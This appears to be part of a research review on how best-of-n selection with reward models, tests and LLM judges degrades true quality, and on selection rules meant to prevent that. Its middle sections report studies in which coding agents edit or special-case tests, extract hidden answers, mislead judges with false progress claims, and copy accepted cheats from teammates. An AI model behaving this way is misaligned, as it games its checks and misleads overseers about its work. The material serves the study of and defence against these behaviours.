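If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is four attempts. By then the model has solved nearly all the easy problems, and most further attempts go to problems on which only a wrong program can pass. A limit of 100 attempts gives a worse result than a single attempt, even though the number of correct programs never falls as the limit rises.

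This design can identify regressional Goodhart. A program passes either because it is correct or because the tests missed its mistake, and the larger suite distinguishes these cases. Heavy tails are not a factor because the score has only two values. A larger K also doesn't produce a new kind of output, because for a given problem the hundredth attempt is as likely to be a false positive as the first. The larger suites can miss mistakes too, so the true false positive rate may be higher than the measured rate.

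Weak tests are still safer than a bad reward model in one respect. If every correct program passes the tests, filtering by them cannot make the programs returned for a problem less accurate than randomly chosen ones. The reward models Starling and InternLM2 7B did select programs that were less accurate than random ones on MBPP+, whose problems come from the same collection.

Newer generators may raise or lower these numbers. Huang, Yano, Gui and their colleagues all used generators from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a reward model or a short test suite to catch. Gallego's experiment used current models and a stricter check, but those models saw test results after every round, so the experiment's failure rate cannot be applied to independent attempts.

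## Observed cases in which outputs influence their own evaluation

In the experiments so far, the score only measured the outputs. An AI agent that can edit files, read its tests or write text for a judge may also be able to raise its score without doing its task better.

It takes two separate tests to decide which Goodhart effect such a case shows. The effect is causal if the output raised the score by a route that bypasses the task. The best evidence for this is a comparison in which the score changes but the quality of the work does not. The effect may also be adversarial if an agent took that route because the score was in use. The best evidence for that is a comparison that changes only what the agent knows or believes about the scoring.

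### Coding agents that get around their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing collections of coding tasks to contradict the written task. In one example, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. Agents were told to put the written task first and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes has bypassed the task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on repairs to real software and 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to almost zero, but this does not show why the agents got around them, because an agent that cannot see the tests loses both the means and the reason to do so.

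The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop and report any flawed test. Some of its behaviour may therefore have been a guess about what the user wanted, in which case the effect would be causal but not adversarial. That explanation fits OpenAI's o3 less well, since it still got around the tests 33% of the time under the strict prompt.

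Rates measured on impossible tasks are weak evidence about ordinary work, where honest effort can succeed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of ordinary programming. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the code passed its own tests while failing the original ones. If the steps were independent, zero cases in 504 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The steps were not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

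Cheating is more common in some evaluations of difficult work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, measured tasks by how long they take humans and estimated the length at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In some runs, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's abilities.

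*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some.

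*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports an inflated score of 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, achieved by agents that had access to files and found answers left over from earlier evaluations. The same system scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. The missing tools may account for part of that gap, but the agents with file access had also passed a case that no agent could pass honestly.

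### Text that misleads a judge

When a language model acts as judge, an agent can change its score just by describing its work differently. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 records of agents using websites and rewrote only the agents' written reasoning, leaving the actions, screenshots and task outcomes the same. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten records.

False claims of progress raised the false-positive rate (the share of failed runs that a judge accepts) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Some judges were more robust. For example, blaming invented technical problems raised o4-mini's rate by 7.5 points. Because only the text changed, these results are strong evidence that it caused the increases. They are not evidence of adversarial behavior by the models being judged, because the researchers chose the misleading text.

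This kind of intervention changes how likely an accepted run is to be a real success, which selection from a fixed pool cannot do. Suppose 30% of runs succeed and a judge accepts 90% of these. If it also accepts 30% of the failures, 56% of accepted runs are real successes. If misleading reasoning leads it to accept 57% of the failures instead, only 40% of accepted runs are real successes.

Text can mislead a judge without describing any work. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Best-of-n would seldom have such an answer to select, because a model trying to answer a question would rarely write a lone colon, but a person submitting answers to the judge could do so deliberately.

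### Whether agents act because of the score

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of o3 saved during an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the automated grader rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

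A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. If it had been obeying the leadership, the pattern would have been the opposite. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore changed its behaviour on the same task.

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to another goal. In either case, the model prioritized the grader's preferences over its developers', as an agent with other goals would. However, it did so by breaking a promise rather than by tampering with a test, and the models studied were intermediate versions of a model without safety training.

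Evidence from released models is less direct. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited scoring code while showing awareness that users would not want this. That awareness rules out simple misunderstanding in those cases, but it does not show what the models were aiming at. AISI found that models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so that reasoning often cannot show their aim either.

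### How selection amplifies manipulation

Suppose an agent attempts a task many times, and 2% of the runs manipulate the check and always pass. Of the remaining 98%, one in ten passes honestly, which is 9.8% of all runs. The check therefore accepts 11.8% of runs, and the manipulated share of these is

2 ÷ 11.8 = 17%.

If 2% of agent runs manipulate a test and always pass, and 10% of the other runs pass without manipulating it, about 17% of the accepted runs are manipulated. Selection makes manipulation about 8.5 times as common among the runs the user sees, even though it doesn't cause any of the manipulation.

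The amplification is greatest on hard tasks, where few honest runs pass:

| Honest runs that pass | Accepted runs that are manipulated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 67% |
| None | 100% |

With a pass-or-fail check, these shares stay the same regardless of the number of attempts. With best-of-n selection on a graded score, the manipulated share of winners rises from 18% at n = 10 to 87% at n = 100 if manipulation earns the maximum score and honest runs score less.

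METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on its hardest tasks, close to the figure in the example. The share of all runs in which agents cheat cannot be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how often honest runs pass. Assuming cheating always works, a 16% share of successes would mean agents cheated in 1.9% of all runs if honest runs pass 10% of the time, or in 8.7% if honest runs pass half the time.

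*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether selection amplifies shortcuts such as editing the tests or copying a reference solution. At each turn, a selector model chose among possible actions by how much progress they seemed to make. Shortcuts were rare with and without selection, and no selection setting differed significantly from its baseline. This is reassuring about that system, but it is a weak test of the arithmetic above, because the final tests were not used to select runs and a moderate increase in such a rare behaviour would be hard to detect.

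### Agents that copy accepted cheating

The arithmetic assumes that one run does not influence the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, and each included one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for the test inputs. In most of the team experiments, a shared record showed agents their teammates' code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

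Most experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

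An accepted cheat might spread because agents take the label as permission or because the code shows them how to pass. Vaid found evidence for both:

- **Permission.** Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code stayed the same.
- **Method.** An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

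One sentence about scoring may be enough to start agents cheating. When the instructions said that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without having seen any teammate's code. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. This comparison also mixes lone agents with teams, but working alone probably does not explain the difference, because lone agents cheated only 7% of the time in an earlier experiment. The result suggests that some agents cheat because of how the task is scored, but it does not show that they have a lasting goal.

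These experiments show that accepting one output can change what other agents write. The average quality of accepted work can then fall as the record fills up, even though the check and the model's weights stay the same. Vaid also planted single cheaters in networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the networks' next problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

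The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to change what a problem meant without changing its text, so the checker passed a proof of something trivial. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for useful techniques. This account has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than Vaid's that the library caused the spread. The case also shows that a proof checker protects a selector only if the agents cannot alter what it checks.

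Vaid's results do not show that drawing more candidates in best-of-n causes cheating. Vaid did not select a winner from an independent pool, and best-of-n candidates never see one another. If 16 independent agents each cheat with probability 7%, about one cheats on average. If they work in turn, and each agent's probability of cheating rises to 94% once the record contains a cheat, the average rises to 6.5. The chance that at least one cheats is 69% in both cases, because copying can begin only after the first cheat. Only cheats pass on these tasks, so 69% is also the chance that a system returning any passing program would return a cheat.

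The sentence about acceptance is more relevant to best-of-n. If a developer describes the selector in the prompt, the pool could already be full of outputs that exploit the selector when selection starts.

### Training or selection

Suppose a company trains a model against one coding grader, and the model later exploits a similar one while its weights are fixed. Researchers could call this a training effect, because the model learned the behaviour during training, or an inference-time effect, because the exploit occurs only when the model is run against the new grader.

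There is good evidence that training affects how models respond to their graders. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, an early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time under one set of beliefs about the grader and 24% under the other. Late in training, the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. They also found an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 33 points in an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests. AISI likewise attributes much of the variation in cheating between models to training techniques, since cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

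But results from Vaid and from Zhong and colleagues show that the same weights can behave very differently in different contexts. Experience within a single run also affects behavior. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a hidden way to get the solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between measured and real improvement widened as coding agents took more steps. Selection among independent outputs cannot explain the first result and need not explain the second, because an agent's earlier steps affect its later ones.

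The two sides partly address different questions. Training affects how likely a model is to exploit a grader in a given context. The prompt and earlier feedback determine the context, and selection determines how many exploits reach the user. For example, training might raise the share of manipulated runs from 0.2% to 2%, while 10% of the other runs still pass without manipulation.

| | One run, no selection | Accepted runs |
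|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| After training | 2% | 17% |

Training alone and selection alone each add 1.8 percentage points. Together they add almost 17, so most of the increase requires both, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Training can also make an exploit common enough for selection to find. Wahi points out that a language model usually gives some probability to every possible text, but an exploit may be too rare to turn up in sampling. If training raises its frequency from one in a billion to one in 50, the chance that it appears among 64 samples in best-of-64 rises from almost zero to 73%.

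Researchers could measure these contributions by running the model before and after training on the same prompts, with one candidate and with many. Højmark and colleagues varied the training, Vaid and Zhong and colleagues varied the context, and *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* varied the selection, but none varied all three. Knowing each contribution would help a developer decide what to fix. In the example, dropping selection after training would lower the manipulated share from 17% to 2%, and lowering it further would require a different model, a different prompt or a check that the agent cannot manipulate.

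## Trials of selection rules meant to prevent the decline

Changing how a system uses its scores usually takes less work than building a better reward model. Researchers have proposed rules that limit n, follow the score less strictly, or add a second score.

### Choosing n from labelled examples

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of outputs whose true utility is known to find the best value of n. The utility labels could come from people or from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer.

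1. Score the sampled outputs with the proxy and convert each score to its quantile u.
2. Estimate Q(u), the average true utility at each quantile.
3. Solve ∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0 for n, and round to a whole number.

The integral is the rate at which the winner's expected true utility changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. Suppose true utility equals u for the lowest-scoring 90% of outputs and 0 for the top 10%. Setting the integral to zero then gives n = 2.6, which rounds to 3. Expected true utility is 0.41 with one candidate, 0.49 with three and 0.10 with 20.

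HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-n, or tune Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates. With evenly spread scores, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for its average score. Best-of-Poisson does not prevent a decline by itself, since true utility in the trials rose and then collapsed much as it did with best-of-n.

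In one trial, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top-scoring ones. When the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true utility than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. A more realistic trial used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, with small reward models as proxies and a larger one as the standard. Tuned soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-n curve and stayed there as n grew. Best-of-n can reach the same peak with fewer candidates if n is chosen correctly, so the benefit of soft selection here is that a large n does no harm.

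HedgeTune relies on the claim that true utility has at most one turning point, which is not always true. In the earlier counterexample, where true utility rises, falls and rises again, the equation has one solution near n = 3, where true utility has a local peak, and another near n = 45, where it is lowest. Plotting the whole curve avoids this mistake.

A value of n chosen on labelled prompts also has to work on new ones. Gui and colleagues tested whether it does on their 65 pairs of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. They split the prompts for each pair in half. If the four top-scoring answers were worse than average on one half, they capped n at the value that worked best there and measured the effect on the other half. Then they swapped the halves and repeated the test.

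The cap raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 across all 65 pairs (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). Essentially all of this gain came from the six pairs with below-average top answers, where correctness rose by an average of 9.2 points. Four of those six gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The best n for these six pairs was 1 or 2, so the cap worked mainly by turning selection off or nearly off.

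A version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of scores also gained about 9.2 points on the six pairs, and it gained 0.68 points overall. These figures imply that soft selection lost an average of about 0.2 points on the other 59 pairs, where there was little to fix. The overall difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

Both HedgeTune and the cap respond to a fall in true utility among high-scoring outputs, whatever its cause. They can therefore limit regressional Goodhart effects from heavy-tailed noise as well as extremal ones, but they do not make the scores more accurate.

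### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no correctness labels. Once the system has drawn at least 32 candidates, the rule fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to their scores, on the assumption that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the rule estimates n*, the number of candidates at which the highest-scoring incorrect answer should score as high as the highest-scoring correct one. The system stops sampling once it has drawn n* candidates.

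The rule was tested on scores from RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which best-of-n accuracy often declines as the number of candidates grows. Where accuracy declined, the rule gave higher accuracy than best-of-n and needed far fewer candidates. It gave no improvement where accuracy kept rising, as expected.

Even with a perfect fit, the rule can stop too late, because accuracy can peak long before n*, as in the earlier example where n* was 259. The rule's minimum of 32 candidates also means it could not have helped with the six failing pairs in Gui and colleagues' data.

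The assumption about the means is a bigger weakness. Incorrect answers had the higher mean score in 11% of the problems that Yano and colleagues examined. If their scores also have the larger spread, accuracy falls from the start, but the rule treats them as correct and never stops sampling. If their scores have the smaller spread, the rule may stop before accuracy recovers. Yano and colleagues argue that such mistakes are rare in practice and suggest a stricter stopping condition to reduce them.

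The rule targets declines that occur because incorrect answers have more variable scores, whether the effect is regressional or extremal.

### Limiting how far selection can favour an output

InferenceTimePessimism, by Huang and colleagues, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. A parameter β sets the amount of caution.

1. Draw n candidates from the reference model and score them.
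2. Find the threshold τ for which the average of max(0, (U − τ)/β) over the candidates is 1. This quantity is each candidate's weight.
3. Go through the candidates in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If the system accepts none, it returns an ordinary sample.

Suppose a large pool has equal numbers of answers that score 1, 2 and 3, and β = 1. The threshold is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2. Two-thirds of the time, the rule selects an answer that scores 3, and it never selects one that scores 1.

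As n grows, InferenceTimePessimism converges to the best distribution under the chi-squared penalty described earlier. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the top-scoring output has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, best-of-1,000,000 returns it 63% of the time, while InferenceTimePessimism would return it at most about 11 times in a million. The rule therefore protects against rare, badly overrated outputs, which are the typical extremal case, and against rare, large regressional errors.

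The guarantee compares the rule with any alternative way of choosing outputs. Let ε be the score's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs. Let C, the coverage coefficient, be the average ratio of an output's probability under the alternative to its probability under the reference model, taken over the alternative's outputs. Once n is large enough for the chosen β, the rule's average true utility falls short of the alternative's by at most a constant times

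√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C·ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples and scores outputs can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-n can do worse even with the best n, because its shortfall can shrink only as ε^(2/3).

Even with a cautious selection rule, the guarantee is of little use if the reference model rarely writes good answers, because the coverage term C is then large. If the alternative returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, C is 1 divided by the share of the reference model's answers that are correct. With ε = 0.1, the term √C·ε is 0.14 when half the answers are correct. It is 1 when one in 100 is correct, which guarantees nothing if true utility lies between 0 and 1.

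The guarantee also allows true utility to start above the guaranteed level and fall towards it as n grows, but not below it.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule in the same experiment in which accuracy fell with the OpenAssistant reward model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, with the result for best-of-8,192 in brackets.

| Task | OpenAssistant | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
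|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 (−5.6) | +5.6 (+4.1) | +12.0 (+12.1) | +12.4 (+13.1) |
| MMLU | −0.7 (−5.6) | +14.3 (+7.6) | +24.5 (+25.4) | +21.1 (+16.2) |
| MATH | +3.4 (+3.3) | +18.4 (+15.4) | +41.5 (+41.7) | +26.7 (+21.7) |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly prevented the loss on GSM8K, but its result there was no better than a single answer, within the margin of error. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. They suggest that the differences are small because true utility here depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

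### Adapting caution to the scores

A fixed amount of caution may give up useful gains on prompts where the scores are reliable. Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, therefore sets it separately for each prompt. It estimates κ, which is large when many scores lie close to the maximum, and calculates

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ was the median κ across prompts in the main trials. With scores r between 0 and 1, each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to

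[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1 and α close to 1, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5. The ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues wrongly treat α = 2 as equivalent to InferenceTimePessimism. InferenceTimePessimism subtracts a threshold and can exclude the lower-scoring candidate completely, while the linear formula can never favour the better of these two candidates by more than a factor of two. Their printed formula for InferenceTimePessimism also omits the threshold. If their trials used that formula, they compared Best-of-Tails with a weaker rule than the original.

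The trials covered GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates, as well as open-ended instructions judged by another reward model. True utility often peaked and then declined under best-of-n, and it levelled off early under the pessimistic rule. Best-of-Tails reached higher true utility than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline. These results support an intermediate amount of caution, but they are weaker evidence for adapting that amount to each prompt, because the trials mainly compared Best-of-Tails with the two extremes. Half the prompts have α above 1.5 by construction, so a fixed α of 1.5 would be a useful control.

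The rule is meant to guard against extremal effects by being more cautious where many candidates have very high scores. It does not guarantee that true utility will keep rising. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can also be wrong when the scores form several clusters.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If a reward model fails mainly on unusual outputs, a system can try to detect those outputs directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network, without correctness labels, to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the generator. The network should predict poorly on unfamiliar answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. This rule targets extremal Goodhart more directly than the others in this section.

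They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored each answer with the OpenAssistant reward model. The prediction network was trained only on answers to problems from the GSM8K training set.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak → n = 512 | MATH-500, peak → n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
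| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tasks. On the two that differed from its training data, however, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer. On those two tasks, the penalty alone was therefore a better selector than the score it was meant to correct.

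Part of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong, long-winded and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. An answer in the usual format is more familiar, and automatic grading may also be more likely to mark it correct.

When the network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same penalty weight. Larger prediction networks fitted the features better but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues explain that these networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well, so prediction errors no longer identified those answers.

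Their theorem covers only a simplified case in which true utility is a linear function of an answer's features. Under fairly strong conditions, the penalty's advantage over best-of-n then grows at least in proportion to √(log n). Outside that case, the penalty may lower the score of an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good, and it does not penalize familiar mistakes.

### Adding a safety filter

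Many systems use a second score to reject unsafe answers before ranking the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when this filter sometimes lets unsafe answers through. The reward model then ranks these alongside the safe ones, and if it tends to give them the highest scores, a larger n makes an unsafe answer more likely to be selected.

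In their simulation, about one in 40 answers that passed the filter was unsafe, and the unsafe answers' scores varied five times as much as the safe ones'. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192. This can happen even when both scores have a tiny average error. If a fraction f of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter, and outscore every safe one, best-of-n returns an unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

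In a test with real models, Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier checked whether the top-ranked answer was safe.

| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe winners at n = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe winners at n = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
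| Of these, no safe answer had passed | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Of these, an unsafe answer outscored a safe one | 11.7 points | 5.3 points |

The answers and the filter's decisions were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the answers. Filter accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the safety of the combined system.

Wachi and colleagues also applied chi-squared weighting to the answers that passed the filter. This weighting cannot identify unsafe answers that the filter missed, but it limits how much selection can increase their share. For example, if 1% of the filtered answers are unsafe and the coverage coefficient relative to the filtered answers is at most 2, at most about 11% of the answers returned are unsafe, however large n is. With Beaver, the rule stayed closer to the original unsafe rate than ordinary selection did. With Skywork,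 it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection, because it also weakened a helpful tendency to favor safe answers.

### Whether scores alone can reveal the problem

Hsu and colleagues use only the scores to decide how cautious to be, while Gui and colleagues argue that a developer needs to know which of the top-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues compared warning signs using the 130 tests of their cap, two for each pair of task and reward model. The cap clearly helped in nine tests, eight in programming and one in graduate-level science. They measured each sign by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case where the cap helped above a random case where it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

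| Warning sign | Needs correctness labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four answers worse than average | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low accuracy at ranking pairs | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Wide spread among the top scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The two signs that use labels did about equally well, so on these data a developer who already knows a reward model's ranking accuracy would gain little from measuring the top four answers separately. Measuring the top answers has a clearer advantage when a flaw affects only the highest scores, but these pools are too small to test that case.

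The poor result for spread does not directly refute Best-of-Tails. Gui and colleagues could not run that method because these data lacked the information needed to rescale the scores, and they did not use κ to measure spread. They also asked which pairs of task and reward model needed a smaller n, whereas Best-of-Tails adjusts its caution from prompt to prompt.

The earlier example gives a more general reason to doubt any diagnosis from scores alone. Half the answers in it are correct, and one group of scores has mean 1 and spread 1 while the other has mean 0 and spread 1.3. Best-of-16 is right 71% of the time if the first group is the correct one and 29% of the time if the second is. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so every estimate from unlabelled scores is the same too.

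A selection rule that uses no labels therefore has to rely on an assumption about where the reward model's errors are. Yano and colleagues assume that correct answers score higher on average. Hsu and colleagues choose α by minimising an upper bound on the loss, which has to allow for errors where they would do the most harm. This can be a sensible precaution, but it does not show whether a particular reward model overrates bad answers.

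A developer can check best-of-100 on 500 prompts with only 500 labels, by scoring all 50,000 answers automatically and labelling the winners. This measures accuracy to within about four percentage points. Labelling one random answer per prompt as well would show whether selection is more accurate than picking at random.

### Why these rules cannot repair a check that outputs can manipulate

In the earlier example of an agent that sometimes manipulates a test, 17% of the passing runs were manipulated. A rule that uses only the test result treats all passing runs alike, so no choice of n, temperature or β changes that share.

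Even with accurate labels, HedgeTune or a cap might not result in a smaller n. A passing run is an honest success 83% of the time, compared with 9.8% for an unselected run, so selection still looks very worthwhile. Turning selection off would be better only if a manipulated run did about five times as much harm as an honest success did good. The problem is worse if the labels come from the same test, because manipulated runs then count as successes in the calibration data.

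A penalty on unfamiliar outputs can in principle distinguish two runs with the same score, but it may miss manipulated runs. The prediction network learns from the generator's own outputs, which already include manipulated runs, and an altered test log may look just like an ordinary log of a successful run.

The guarantees are also limited because they compare the selected outputs with those of a fixed reference model, using a fixed score. Wachi and colleagues exclude searches in which earlier scores influence later candidates. They suggest that such searches could amplify a filter's mistakes more, but did not test this. In Vaid's experiments, a model that rarely cheated on its own usually cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. A rule that stops selection from making any output more than 11 times as likely offers no protection against cheating once the generator cheats in most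 of its runs.

These are causal Goodhart effects, and sometimes adversarial ones too, so preventing them requires changes to the check or the generator.
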